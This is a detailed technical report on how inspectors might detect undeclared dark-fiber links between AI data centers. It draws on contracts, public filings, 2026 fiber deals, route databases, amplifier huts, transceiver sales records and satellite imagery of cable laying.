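The company that sells dark fiber may not own it. FiberLight's *Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023) lets FiberLight choose the route and obtain any part of it from other owners through leases, subleases or indefeasible rights of use (IRUs). The customer might then know only the endpoints of its strands, and the cable's owner might know only that FiberLight rents some of the strands.

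Durairajan and colleagues traced a chain like this in Florida. The cable company Cox published a map with a connection between Gainesville and Ocala but no exact path. A lease agreement showed that Cox was using Level 3's fiber. The researchers then found a news article with a map of Level 3 fiber used by Comcast, so they added Comcast to the same conduit.

Mergers complicate the search. Level 3 is now part of Lumen, so someone looking for the owner of that Florida cable today would need to know Level 3's history. In 2026, Zayo bought a fiber business with about 90,000 route miles from Crown Castle. Older permits and contracts for those routes may still carry the previous owner's name.

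Two carriers may swap strands on different routes and owe each other little or nothing, so an auditor who follows invoices could miss the exchange. Each carrier's inventory should still list the strands it gave up and the ones it received.

A contract can also let the customer add fiber later. In another agreement on Law Insider, the customer acquired 24 strands in a planned nationwide network, along with a spare conduit. The customer could later pull its own cable through that conduit and gain hundreds of strands without buying another IRU. An inspector who recorded only the 24 strands would seriously underestimate the customer's potential capacity.

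### Filings and other public documents

Public companies in the United States have to file copies of contracts that are important to their business. In the 1990s, when new carriers were building national networks, this rule put some detailed IRUs on the public record. FindLaw's *IRU Agreement* reproduces one that the carrier Qwest signed in 1996. Its list of attachments includes detailed route maps, endpoint cities and equipment sites along the way. A similar agreement on FindLaw, in which Qwest gave the phone company GTE exclusive use of 24 strands, refers to maps of each segment.

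Companies can redact sensitive details before filing. In one IRU on Law Insider, they redacted the size of the cable and the number of strands the customer would receive.

The filing rule reveals less about today's biggest buyers, because a fiber contract is a small purchase for them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $131 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Compute Law Blog. A $1 billion fiber contract is less than 1% of that combined total, so the buyer could probably decide it was not important enough to file. Zayo is privately held and generally does not have to file its contracts.

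When a carrier borrows against its fiber contracts, the bond documents may show how long the contracts last and how much revenue depends on the largest customers, because investors want to know both. The documents are less likely to include a list of strands, which investors have little use for.

Some IRUs also leave a public notice because the buyer wants its interest protected. Compute Law Blog recommends that the buyer require the seller to protect that interest, for example by filing a financing statement, which is a public notice that someone has a claim on particular property. The filing could connect a fiber owner and a customer whose names appear together nowhere else. Because filing is a precaution, the absence of a notice would not prove that there is no IRU.

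Public bodies can be another source. Cities that own fiber may have to release their contracts on request, and in California investor-owned electric utilities need state approval before they lease fiber to others. Ordinary carriers disclose less. In 2008, the FCC withdrew earlier orders that would have required the largest local phone companies to publicly file their terms for dark fiber.

### Three fiber deals from 2026

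The companies behind three large deals in 2026 wanted publicity, and even they left out most of what an inspector would need.

| Deal | Endpoints | Route | Strands | Capacity | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon and Google | Not given | "Several" routes, none named | Not given | Not given | Google |
| Zayo and Nvidia | Cities only | City pairs, no exact paths | Total fiber miles, but not Nvidia's share | Not given | Nvidia, unnamed at first |
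| North Dakota to Chicago | A town and a metropolitan area | One of two routes, in outline | Not given | 200 Tbit/s | End user not named |

The Verizon deal is the least informative. On its second-quarter earnings call, Verizon (2026) announced an agreement worth over $1 billion for Google to connect its data centers with Verizon's dark fiber. The agreement covers several routes, according to Converge Digest's *Verizon Positions AI Connect as New Growth Engine*. Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* quotes analysts who could not tell how long such contracts would last or whether Verizon would build fiber or resell what it had. An inspector would learn which carrier to question, but not which of Google's sites the fiber connects.

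In April, Zayo announced that an unnamed customer had committed to its expansion. It listed six new routes totaling 3,000 miles, including one from Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. It also listed nine overbuilds, which add fiber along existing routes, totaling more than 5,000 miles. In August it named the customer as Nvidia. Casper (2026) reported in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that a Zayo spokesperson said Nvidia was a customer and not an investor. By August, Zayo counted ten markets for overbuilds.

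Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning* gives the target for Zayo's wider plan as 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including more than 8,000 with Nvidia. But Zayo describes the 15,000 miles as builds and overbuilds together. Less than 40% of the Nvidia mileage is on new routes, so anyone looking for 8,000 miles of new corridor there would be looking for more than twice as much as Zayo plans.

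Zayo did not publish strand counts, but its totals of 15 million fiber miles and 8,000 route miles imply an average of about 1,900 strands per route. With Meta's equipment, that many strands could carry about 48 Pbit/s. This figure includes all the fiber Zayo is adding, and Zayo plans to keep a significant part of it for other customers, so the average gives almost no idea of how much Nvidia will use.

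The companies behind the North Dakota route disclosed the most, though they sold lit capacity because dark fiber was in short supply. Nokia (2026), which supplied the equipment, and the integrator t3 Broadband described one end only as a major data center development in North Dakota. Aureon's *100TB Route Press Kit* names the town, Ellendale, and gives the route to Chicago through Iowa Falls. Another carrier, Midco, provides the northern part of the route, and Aureon provides the rest. Ellendale has only about 1,100 residents, so an inspector could probably identify the data center.

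On May 18, Midco (2026) announced its side of the project, a five-year agreement with a company called Switch for more than 500 circuits of 400 gigabits per second each over two separate routes. Aureon's 100-terabit route is probably one of the two. If the circuits are evenly split, each route would need four fiber pairs with one band of wavelengths, or two pairs with both bands.

Converge Digest's *Midco, Switch Sign 500 x 400G Deal* notes that the companies did not name the end customer. Switch, Midco and Aureon are all intermediaries to that customer, and each may hold a different part of the records. The circuits' final destination is also unclear, because they could continue from Chicago to another AI site.

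The link was also partly in service before it was announced. Broadband Communities reports that the first circuits were working within six weeks of the contract, that all 200 terabits were working within four and a half months, and that Midco finished in July. If both periods began at signing, the first circuits were running by late April, about three weeks before the announcement. Midco then handed operational control to its client, so it may now know less about the link than it did during construction.

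### Commercial route databases

Firms such as GeoTel and FiberLocator sell digital maps of fiber routes, mainly to companies looking for a carrier. Much of the information comes from the carriers, which benefit from showing where they can offer service but have little reason to show who leases which strands. A company that built a network for its own use has no fiber service to sell and may not supply a map.

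Buyers have little public evidence of how accurate these products are, beyond their resemblance to the InterTubes map. A verifier could test a database against declared links. If the database shows a cable along 45 of 50 declared links, it would probably show one along 78% to 97% of all similar links. The share could be much lower for undeclared links, since their owners may avoid publicity.

The test would also need to include pairs of sites with no link. A good map of American fiber routes will show a possible path between nearly any two data centers, so an inspector who treated each path as a sign of an undeclared link could have a false alarm rate close to 100%. A more complete map would make this worse because it would show more paths.

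Durairajan and colleagues used some maps that were several years old, reasoning that conduits rarely go out of use and new ones take a long time to build. Old maps are therefore reasonable for locating conduits, but they are less reliable for identifying a cable's current owner, since the cable may have been sold recently. Even a frequently updated database may not reveal a change in capacity. It could show the same cables between Ellendale and Chicago before and after Midco added 200 terabits of capacity.

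Licensing terms could also limit how inspectors use a map. Sellers usually restrict copying and sharing, but an international inspectorate would want to show the data to several governments and perhaps use it in a formal accusation. It would have to negotiate those rights before buying. It should also ask when each carrier last supplied its routes, because one database can mix recent maps with very old ones.

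### Why traceroute misses private links

Traceroute is free and needs no cooperation from a network's owner, so it may appeal to someone looking for hidden links. It sends a series of small messages, each with a limit on how many routers it can reach. The first can reach only one router, which discards it and returns an error message with the router's address. Each later message gets one router further, until the sender has a list of the routers on the way to the destination.

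This only works on a link that carries the sender's messages. Routers at an AI site would send outsiders' traffic over the site's public internet connections and reserve the private link for data moving between the two sites, and an outsider normally cannot change that. Public routing data has the same limitation, because networks announce the paths that others can use and do not need to announce a private link.

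Even when messages cross a leased fiber, traceroute doesn't reveal the cable. Amplifiers and the equipment that combines wavelengths handle only light, so they never read a message's hop limit or return an error. A 700-mile route with 13 amplifier huts can appear as a single hop between two routers, and researchers have to guess which of several cables the data took.

An inspector should therefore give almost no weight to a traceroute that finds no link between two AI sites, since the result would probably be the same if a link existed.

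Someone who rents computers at both sites can learn more by timing messages between them. At WhiteFibre's two data centers, a result close to the company's figure of 0.9 milliseconds would suggest a nearly direct path. The test would not show how much data the link could carry, and it is impossible at sites that do not rent computers to outsiders, which may include many of the largest training sites.

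### What inspectors could buy and what they would need legal power to see

For a pair of declared sites, inspectors could use a commercial map to list cable owners to question. They could add companies named in public filings and deal announcements, and look for firms that appear in several of these sources.

Inspectors could also ask carriers for quotes on dark fiber between two sites. A carrier that has none left must have sold it or be keeping it for itself. A shortage is weak evidence of a link between the sites, because fiber is scarce on many routes. But a recent shortage that no known customer explains could help inspectors decide where to start.

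Carriers that did not win a contract may also know about it. Priscilla Favors, who runs wholesale sales at Aureon, told Lightwave that many companies were looking for a solution on the North Dakota route and that other carriers had approached Aureon about it. Several firms therefore knew that someone wanted a very large connection from Ellendale to Chicago. Some might answer an inspector's questions voluntarily, though confidentiality agreements would probably prevent others.

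To identify who uses particular strands, inspectors would generally need the legal power to see contracts. They should ask for the attachments as well as the main text, since the attachments often contain the maps and strand numbers. They would also need the amendments, subleases and orders for amplifier space. The power would have to cover brokers too, because one exempt company could leave a gap in the chain of contracts.

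An inspector could start a search at each site. Under FiberLight's terms, for example, the carrier ends a customer's strands at a panel or similar equipment specified in the order. The inspector could identify who supplied the strands at each panel, ask where that company got them, and continue until reaching the owner of the cable. If the two searches lead to the same strands, or to strands joined in an exchange building, the inspector has found the link.

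## Amplifier huts and optical transport equipment

A long fiber route usually has an amplifier hut every 80 to 100 kilometers, which an inspector can see from a public road without asking a carrier for its contracts. Huts are good evidence of where long-distance cables run, but they provide little evidence of who uses them. A link between two nearby sites may not need any huts. Every link has transceivers, but they are small, and companies buy so many that the hundred or so in a modest undeclared link would be hard to notice.

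### Loss and amplifier spacing

Glass scatters and absorbs light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light. Ordinary fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer. For a span, the stretch of fiber between one amplifier and the next:

*loss of a span = loss per kilometer × length + loss at splices and connectors*

The operator has to keep each span's total loss within the loss budget, the largest loss the equipment can compensate for. Excluding splices and connectors, an 80-kilometer span loses 16 dB, so 2.5% of the light reaches the far end. A 100-kilometer span loses 20 dB, so 1% does.

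A 700-mile (1,127-kilometer) route, roughly the distance between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, needs 15 spans if none can exceed 80 kilometers. There is a hut between each span and the next, which makes 14 huts. With spans of up to 100 kilometers, the route needs 11. (Spans of exactly 50 miles are slightly longer than 80 kilometers and would bring the 14 down to 13.)

Two American research networks have roughly this spacing. Internet2 (2014) listed more than 250 racks of amplifiers along 15,717 miles of dark fiber, or about one every 101 kilometers. ESnet, the Department of Energy's network, was installing equipment at over 300 sites along about 15,000 miles, or about one every 80 kilometers, according to ESnet (2020). Some of those sites were probably laboratories or exchange buildings.

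Amplifiers also add noise, which builds up from one span to the next. On a very long route, the operator may have to regenerate the signal by converting the light back into electrical data and resending it with another transceiver. The BLM approved an older line through Colorado, Wyoming and Utah with nine amplifier sites and two regeneration stations. Some 800-gigabit transceivers now reach more than 1,000 kilometers, so a modern 1,127-kilometer route might need one regeneration station or none.

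Links shorter than about 80 kilometers generally don't need a hut, according to a Nokia announcement on Telecom Ramblings. Strong amplifiers inside the data centers can extend that distance to about 150 kilometers, as in Meta's design. If two sites are 60 kilometers apart, the absence of huts between them therefore isn't evidence that they are unconnected. This is a serious limitation, because joint training works best over short distances.

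### What an observer would see

AECOM's *Special Land Use Permit (SLUP) Application* (2026) describes a planned hut site in Stone Mountain, Georgia, near Atlanta. The site is a vacant lot of about 1.2 acres between a strip mall and some houses. It would start with two prefabricated concrete buildings, each 24 by 36 feet and 12.5 feet high, and could grow to four. Power would come from the overhead line along the road, with gas-fired generators as backup.

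Each building would have six cooling units on its outside walls, running day and night. AECOM, an engineering firm, calculated that four buildings would exceed the county's noise limit, so it added an 8-foot concrete-block wall. A 20-foot-wide drive would lead to the road, but the only regular traffic would be a pickup truck about once a month.

Rural sites look rougher. The County of San Diego's *Zoning Administrator Hearing Report* (2025) covers a Zayo site near the Mexican border that has a gravel driveway, power poles and a razor-wire fence. Many huts are much smaller than the ones in Georgia. Nokia describes the typical amplifier site as a small hut with room for one rack of equipment. Plastic posts with orange caps often mark the buried cable between huts and may show the owner's name and telephone number.

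From outside, a hut is easy to confuse with other utility buildings, so an inspector would also want the permit file. Searching permit records only for "amplifier" could miss huts filed under other names. DeKalb County had no land-use category for amplifier huts, so AECOM applied under the closest one, "attached wireless communication facility". San Diego County's report calls Zayo's new building a "wireless telecommunications building", although it is meant to serve fiber cables.

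Permit files can also show how a site has grown. San Diego County first approved the site near the border in 1998. It allowed four more buildings in 2001, permitted one of them to be completed in 2014 and approved two hydrogen fuel cells in 2019. In 2025, county staff recommended approving an additional building, which would measure 846 square feet. The plans include the site's coordinates and show where new fiber would enter.

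Some huts are inside other facilities. Ambler Access' *BLM Comm Amendment Cover Letter* describes plans for 11-by-11-foot regeneration huts within the maintenance stations of a proposed road in Alaska, alongside radio towers and satellite dishes. In cities, a carrier can put amplifiers in an existing exchange building. An inspector who counts only roadside huts may therefore find fewer than the formula predicts, even on a complete route.

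### How much a hut reveals

A series of huts at regular intervals is strong evidence that a long-haul cable runs between two places. New huts can also reveal a route before it is finished. For example, Zayo placed the first three huts on its Dallas to El Paso route before most of the construction was done.

New amplifier huts are common. Lumen (2025) reported construction at 176 amplifier sites, on a network with over 1,000 amplifier shelters. A 700-mile undeclared route would add about 14 huts. If inspectors investigated every new hut in the country, most of their cases would be ordinary carrier projects, so they should concentrate on corridors between declared sites.

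Huts also rarely show whose fiber strands pass through them. AECOM's application says that both private and public network providers would use the fiber in Stone Mountain. The applicant, Middle Mile Infrastructure, shares its name with the Meta subsidiary that built fiber in West Virginia, but the application letter describes it only as a private utility company.

A company with a long private network may own no huts, because dark fiber customers can use space in the seller's buildings. Lumen, for example, supplies ESnet with both fiber and space for equipment. An inspector could not tell from the road that one of those buildings held ESnet equipment.

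Hut size is becoming a less reliable guide to fiber capacity. According to Nokia's *Scale-across networking*, one rack of the company's new amplifiers can serve 160 fiber pairs, 40 times as many as older equipment and eight times as many as the best conventional equipment. The 120 pairs in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run would need 30 racks of the older amplifiers in every hut, but only one rack of the new ones. Cignal AI expected the new amplifier in the second half of 2026.

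A hut's electricity use is also a poor guide to how many fiber pairs are lit. Sohanpal, Sillekens and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission*, modeled an 800-kilometer link with ten spans of ordinary fiber. The amplifiers for one strand drew about 13 watts in total, excluding monitoring equipment, so lighting another pair might add only a few watts at each hut. Level 3 told the CPUC that it planned a 300-kilowatt generator for a site with up to four huts. Even if real amplifiers draw ten times as much as in the model, an electricity meter would not reveal one more lit pair.

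To find out how many strands are in use, an inspector would have to go inside with the carrier's permission, or obtain its records.

### Hollow-core fiber

Hollow-core fiber guides light through air instead of glass, which reduces loss and delay. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) traces the best reported loss from 0.65 dB per kilometer in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and 0.091 more recently. The loss in solid glass fiber cannot fall much below 0.14 dB per kilometer.

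The record for lowest loss fell further in 2026. Saber and Jiang (2026) report a loss of 0.040 dB per kilometer for a fiber from the Chinese maker YOFC in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*. In September, YOFC announced 0.032 dB per kilometer, according to 凤凰网's *创全球最低传输损耗纪录！长飞空芯光纤衰减突破至0.032dB/km* (2026). Fiber in regular production has a higher loss, at 0.10 to 0.15 dB per kilometer.

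The table shows how lower loss could affect the number of huts on a 1,127-kilometer route. The rows for glass allow 16 dB of loss per span. The hollow-core rows use the spacing that Sohanpal and colleagues found most energy-efficient.

| Fiber | Loss per kilometer | Spacing | Huts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass from about 2000 | 0.22 dB | 73 km | 15 |
| Ordinary glass | 0.20 dB | 80 km | 14 |
| Lumen's newer glass | 0.17 dB | 94 km | 11 |
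| Hollow-core, best regular production | 0.10 dB | 116 km | 9 |
| Hollow-core, near the laboratory record | 0.05 dB | 231 km | 4 |

The hollow-core figures are uncertain. For ordinary glass fiber, the same model puts the most energy-efficient spacing at only 46 kilometers, far less than most operators choose, probably because the model omits the cost of building huts. Real hollow-core spans may therefore be longer than the table suggests. However, an operator that wanted to maximize capacity would use shorter spans. For fiber with a loss of 0.10 dB, the model's best spacing for capacity is about 60 kilometers, which would require more huts than ordinary glass fiber links have today.

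Field trials have shown that hollow-core fiber can eliminate amplifier huts on medium-length links. In a trial with China Telecom and the equipment company Dekoli, YOFC sent 51.3 terabits per second over 206.5 kilometers with no amplifier along the way, according to TrendForce. That is as much as Meta's equipment carries on one fiber pair. Ordinary glass fiber would have transmitted less than a ten-thousandth of the light over that distance.

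High-capacity links also work over longer routes. In *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025), Microsoft reports 25.6 terabits per second over 1,439 kilometers.

Hollow-core fiber could also widen the area an inspector has to search. Nokia estimates that data centers using it can be 40% to 50% farther apart with a similar delay. If delay is the main constraint, the range that Papavasileiou and colleagues found best for joint training would extend to 140 or 150 kilometers, up from 100.

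For now, hollow-core fiber is rare enough that buying it is a clue. Saber and Jiang name only six manufacturers or partnerships that are increasing production. YOFC had delivered just over 10,000 kilometers of single strand by September 2026, and a 206.5-kilometer link with one pair would take about 4% of that. The fiber may not stay this rare, since Microsoft had 1,200 kilometers in use and was aiming for 15,000 by late 2026. But *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) reports that the research firm CRU expects widespread adoption to take years because of cost and limited production.

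### Equipment for a 50-terabit link

A link of 50 terabits per second needs 63 transceivers at each end if each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, and a full fiber pair has 64. The table counts the main equipment for one full fiber pair that uses two bands of wavelengths, with a separate amplifier for each band and direction.

| Equipment | 50 km link | 1,127 km link with 14 huts |
|---|---|---|
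| Transceivers at the two ends | 128 | 128 |
| Units that combine and separate wavelengths | 2 | 2 |
| Amplifiers in huts | 0 | 56 |

If the long link needed a regeneration station, it would take another 128 transceivers, two for each wavelength.

The units that combine wavelengths often contain wavelength switches, which can send each wavelength to a different fiber. A simple link between two sites can use fixed filters instead. One of Nokia's switching units handles 64 or more wavelengths, so even the complete link needs very few of them, and counting wavelength switches would reveal little about the link's capacity.

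The number of transceivers is also falling as each one gets faster. According to Nokia, filling two bands took 192 wavelengths with an older generation of equipment and will take 32 with future equipment.

Long-distance transceivers, unlike the ones that connect machines inside a data center, use coherent detection, which recovers the phase of the light as well as its strength. Saber and Jiang put the price of a coherent transceiver at $1,500 to $2,500, compared with $200 to $400 for a simpler type that measures only strength. At those prices, 128 coherent transceivers would cost at most $320,000, too little to stand out in the accounts of a company building large AI sites.

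Hollow-core fiber may blur even this distinction, because it distorts signals less than ordinary fiber does. Saber and Jiang, who work for Huawei, argue that it would let the cheaper transceivers cover 10 to 40 kilometers and expect this to make economic sense between 2027 and 2030. An inspector who tracked only coherent transceivers could then miss links between nearby sites.

### Makers and their sales records

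A few companies make most of the world's long-distance optical systems. The largest include Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome in China, Ciena and Cisco in the United States, and Nokia in Finland. Lightwave's *DoE’s Energy Science Network launches 46.1-Tbps ESnet6* lists Ciena, Infinera and Nokia as the equipment suppliers for ESnet's current network. Nokia has since bought Infinera, so an inspector tracing that equipment would now ask Ciena and Nokia.

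More companies sell plug-in transceivers, but the coherent ones need specialized signal-processing chips that only a few firms design. Parties to an agreement could therefore start keeping records at the chip stage and track the chips into finished transceivers. The agreement would need China's participation, since Chinese manufacturers can supply a complete link.

The makers' most useful records may be their designs for long routes. An engineer needs the length and loss of every span to choose the amplifiers, so the design file for an undeclared link could identify all its huts. An order for 56 amplifiers is also harder to explain than one for 128 transceivers, because the buyer must have a long route to put them on.

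Announcements can give a rough idea of a route's potential capacity. Computer Weekly's *Nokia t3 Broadband Aureon team to deploy optical AI connectivity* names the Nokia models on Aureon's 100-terabit route from North Dakota to Chicago and gives a maximum of 400 terabits per second. An inspector would learn from this that the capacity could quadruple, but not when the increase took place.

Sales records for transceivers are less informative because large companies buy in bulk and decide later where to install them. The smallest connection that Meta describes between two regions needs about 40,000 ports, counting both ends. If Meta bought one long-distance transceiver for each port and kept 1% more as spares, the spares would be enough for three undeclared 50-terabit links.

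### Registries and customs data

A registry could record the serial number, owner and location of every coherent transceiver. Makers already store a serial number in the transceiver's memory, where the router can read it. During a visit, an inspector could compare the router's inventory with the registry and ask about any transceiver that was unregistered or registered to another site.

Finding an undeclared link from the registry alone would be much harder, because owners replace faulty transceivers, move working ones, and return or sell others. If an owner had 40,000 transceivers and could not account for 1% of them, the 128 in a 50-terabit link would be less than a third of the 400 missing. Those 128 would stand out only if the owner could account for well over 99.7% of its stock.

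A registry would work much better for very large links. Each link in Epoch AI's design would take 15,000 transceivers, too many for an owner to pass off as lost or broken. The registry would still have to include transceivers bought before the agreement, and resellers would have to report every transfer. The serial number in a transceiver's memory is weaker evidence than the manufacturer's shipping record, because companies that sell compatible transceivers routinely program that memory themselves.

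Total transceiver shipments are far too large to reveal one link. Cignal AI forecasts that makers will ship more than 160 million high-speed data center transceivers a year by 2030, according to 凤凰网. A set of 128 is less than a millionth of that. Most of the 160 million will presumably be short-range models, so coherent transceiver sales are a fairer comparison, but makers often don't publish quantities. Applied Optoelectronics, for example, did not disclose the number of devices in a deal with $2.2 billion in purchase commitments, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*.

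Customs data have the same problem, but worse. The international customs code that usually applies to transceivers, 8517.62, also covers routers, switches and many other network devices. Public American records of individual shipments mostly cover cargo that arrives by sea, while small, expensive electronics often travel by air. Equipment that a company makes and sells within one country does not go through customs.

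Customs officials can see much more than the public, including the importer and usually a description of the goods. In a country that makes no coherent transceivers and has only a few large buyers, they might notice an unexplained order. In the United States or China, an inspector would learn more by asking the owner of each declared site for its purchase records and comparing them with the manufacturers' sales records.

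## Satellite and aerial imagery of cable laying

Amplifier huts stay visible for decades, but the cable route between them is visible only while crews lay the cable and shortly afterward, because the marks they leave are narrow and often fade within weeks. Satellites can photograph the work without the host country's permission, so a government hiding a link cannot alter the images. Imagery is most useful for finding a newly dug route through open country while crews are still working on it.

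### What each laying method leaves behind

Crews lay cable on land in five main ways. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on soil, rain and season.

| Method | How it works | Mark on the surface | How long it stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench | A machine digs a slot, and crews lay conduit in it and refill it | Bare soil about 12 inches wide, plus heaps of earth and wheel tracks | Months, or years in dry country |
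| Plow | A blade cuts the soil and feeds in conduit behind it | A closed seam up to 12 inches wide, plus tracks | Weeks |
| Narrow cut in a road | A saw cuts a slot in the pavement, and crews fill it | A line of filler, usually an inch or two wide | Until the next repaving, but only from close up |
| Horizontal boring | A drill pushes conduit underground between two pits | A small pit at each end | Weeks |
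| Stringing on poles | Crews hang cable from a bucket truck | Almost none | Only while the truck is there |

Crews often combine several methods on one route. *Choosing the right installation method for underground utilities* (2019), a guide from the equipment maker Vermeer, gives the example of a crew that plows most of a route, uses a trencher in difficult soil and bores under roads.

Plowing can leave very little visible in imagery. The BLM noted in its assessment of Zayo's route from Prineville to Reno that soil falls back over the plow's furrow and leaves almost no bare earth. But a plow needs ground with few rocks, so the agency expected much of the route to need a trench. Some plows are much heavier, such as one described in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Fiber Optic Cable Construction Methods*, a bulldozer that carries or pulls the cable reels and opens a cut 12 inches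 wide and 5 feet deep, usually in one pass.

The strip where crews work is much wider than the cut. The BLM assumed a 20-foot construction strip on the Prineville route. El Defensor Chieftain's *Draft Finding of No Significant Impact*, a public notice for a 6.2-mile fiber line in New Mexico, projected that the work would disturb 22.5 acres, which implies a strip about 30 feet wide. Much of the strip may be flattened grass and wheel tracks, which recover faster than bare soil. On the Prineville route, crews were not supposed to clear or grade the areas where they parked equipment.

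Laying cable along a long route takes one crew months. Hengtong (2025), a cable maker, puts typical progress at 1,000 to 2,000 feet a day with a plow on flat land and 300 to 500 feet with a trencher. At those rates, one crew would need 82 to 164 working days to plow a 50-kilometer route and 328 to 547 to trench it. Crews can go faster in good conditions. Underground Infrastructure (2023), a trade magazine, described one that plowed almost 5,000 feet without stopping.

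Large projects also use several crews. The BLM expected construction on its 93 miles of the Prineville route to take about ten months, or roughly 2,300 feet per working day. A plow crew may therefore pass any given spot in minutes, but there will be work to photograph somewhere along the route for weeks or months.

### What satellites and aircraft can resolve

Each pixel in a satellite image records the average light from one patch of ground. A 0.3-meter (12-inch) trench that crosses a 10-meter pixel fills only 3% of it. If grass reflects 45% of near-infrared light and bare soil reflects 25%, the trench would lower the pixel's value from 45% to 44.4%. Haze or damp grass could easily cause a change that small. If crews stripped the grass from the full 20-foot (6-meter) work strip, the value would fall to 33%, which is much easier to notice. Analysts can also spot a faint change more easily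 when it repeats across hundreds of pixels in a row, as it would along a trench.

The table compares the main sources of images. Most of the satellite figures come from a trial near Paris by Taleb, Boivin and colleagues, reported in *Detection of Construction Sites Near Infrastructures Using Satellite Technologies*. The figures for PlanetScope, a fleet of more than 200 small satellites, come from MapBiomas, a land-monitoring project.

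| Source | Pixel size | How often | Effect of cloud | 0.3 m trench | 6 m work strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free optical | 10 m | Every 2 to 4 days | Blocks the view | 3% of a pixel | 60% of a pixel |
| PlanetScope, commercial optical | 3 m | Daily | Blocks the view | 10% of a pixel | 2 pixels wide |
| SkySat, commercial, taken to order | 0.5 m | Up to daily | Blocks the view | 60% of a pixel | 12 pixels wide |
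| Pléiades Neo, commercial, taken to order | 0.3 m | Up to daily | Blocks the view | 1 pixel wide | 20 pixels wide |
| Sentinel-1, free radar | 5 to 15 m | Every 2 to 4 days | None | 2% to 6% of a pixel | 40% of a pixel to just over 1 pixel wide |
| Helicopter patrol | Depends on observer or camera | Every 1 to 3 weeks | Can prevent the flight | Visible from low altitude | Visible |

The satellites with the sharpest images can pass over a site every day, but they mostly photograph what customers order. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, no single satellite mission offered both the detail and the frequency needed to find short-lived digs. Monitoring companies therefore combine sources. In the Paris trial, software checked the free images for changes every few days, and the company ordered sharp images only of places where something had changed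 or work was already under way.

Ordering sharp images only where free 10-meter images show a change saves money but is poorly suited to plowed cable, because a seam that a sharp image would show may be too faint to appear in a 10-meter one. An inspector with a short list of suspicious corridors should instead order sharp images of all the likely routes.

Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they also work at night. Software compares the strength and phase (where the returning wave is in its cycle) of the echoes in two images of the same place. Metal machines usually produce strong echoes. Digging changes the surface and therefore the phase, but so do growing crops and plowing, which makes farmland harder to monitor.

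Aircraft can provide more detail than satellites. Pipeline patrols usually fly at 300 feet and about 200 kilometers an hour (Ridder 2016, *Pipeline Integrity Management from Space*), so a helicopter could follow a 50-kilometer route in 15 minutes. But some countries have raised the minimum height to 1,000 feet to prevent terrorism, and foreign inspectors would need permission to fly at all.

### Machines, reels and pits

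In sharp images, the equipment is usually easier to recognize than the trench. At a resolution of 0.3 meters per pixel, an 8-meter excavator is more than 25 pixels long and a 2-meter cable reel is six or seven pixels across. Taleb and colleagues used software to detect excavators and trucks, because a single excavator in a field can be the first sign of digging.

Bore pits vary in size, and those planned for the Prineville route were only about 6 square feet, or roughly six pixels in 0.3-meter imagery. Even a pit that small is a more compact patch of bare soil than a closed plow seam, and the drilling rig beside it would be much easier to see.

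The underground vaults may be more useful because they form a pattern. Each needs a hole 3 feet by 4 feet, or about 12 pixels. A single fresh patch of that size would be hard to identify, but a 50-kilometer route with the same vault spacing as the Prineville route would have about 47 to 66 patches beside the same road. The BLM also required a sign about every 500 feet to mark the conduit. Satellite images are unlikely to show the signs, but street-level photographs might.

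### Trials on pipelines and power lines

Published tests of how well satellites detect fiber laying are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from operators of gas pipelines and power lines, who need to know when someone is digging nearby.

Ridder compared radar images with helicopter patrols along about 90 kilometers of Dutch gas pipeline over eight months in 2014 and 2015. The helicopter flew every three weeks, and the satellite supplied six images, 22 to 66 days apart. Together they reported activity at 152 places. The radar found 134 of these (88%) and the helicopter found 80 (53%).

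These percentages overstate the true detection rates because they leave out digs that both methods missed. A better estimate checks each method against the other. The numbers imply that both methods found the same 62 places, so the radar found 78% of the places the helicopter found, and the helicopter found 46% of the places the radar found. If the two methods missed digs independently, there were about 173 active places. The real number was probably higher, since both methods tend to miss short jobs.

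Ridder analyzed 14 helicopter reports that had no match in the radar images. Ten were probably jobs that began and ended between two images, two were false alarms by the helicopter observer, and two were longer jobs that the radar failed to detect.

The operator's extension of its own pipeline system, the part of the trial most relevant to cable laying, accounted for 33 of the 43 places that only the radar found. The helicopter observers did not report these places, although they had been told to report the company's own work. The trial suggests that a long construction project can produce many separate detections, though a gas pipeline needs a much wider trench than fiber does.

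Taleb and colleagues tested a newer system in the summer of 2024, along 70 kilometers of power lines and underground cables near Paris. In two months it produced 165 alerts, which they grouped into 64 activities. Sixty-one were real and three were false alarms, though analysts had removed doubtful alerts before the power company saw them. The researchers did not count missed digs, so the trial gives no detection rate.

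Although there were few false alarms, the power company's staff spent a lot of time on alerts that needed no action. Nearly half the activities were harmless or too far from the line, and most alerts concerned construction the company already knew about. An inspector looking for fiber would have the same problem on a larger scale, because nearly all the alerts would be for real but irrelevant digging.

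Very short jobs remain the main weakness. The National Energy Technology Laboratory (2018) noted that a digging machine can enter a pipeline's right-of-way and damage the pipe in less than 30 minutes. *Satellite-Based Monitoring of Short-Duration Groundworks on Pipelines* (Blauw, Hoefsloot and Ižold) explains that patrols rarely notice a one-day dig unless they pass while it is happening, and that radar has a similar limitation. The researchers tested daily 3-meter images on more than 15 small digs, which the pipeline operator checked in the field. The sample is too small to give a precise detection rate, but daily images are a sensible choice for detecting a plow crew that moves on every day.

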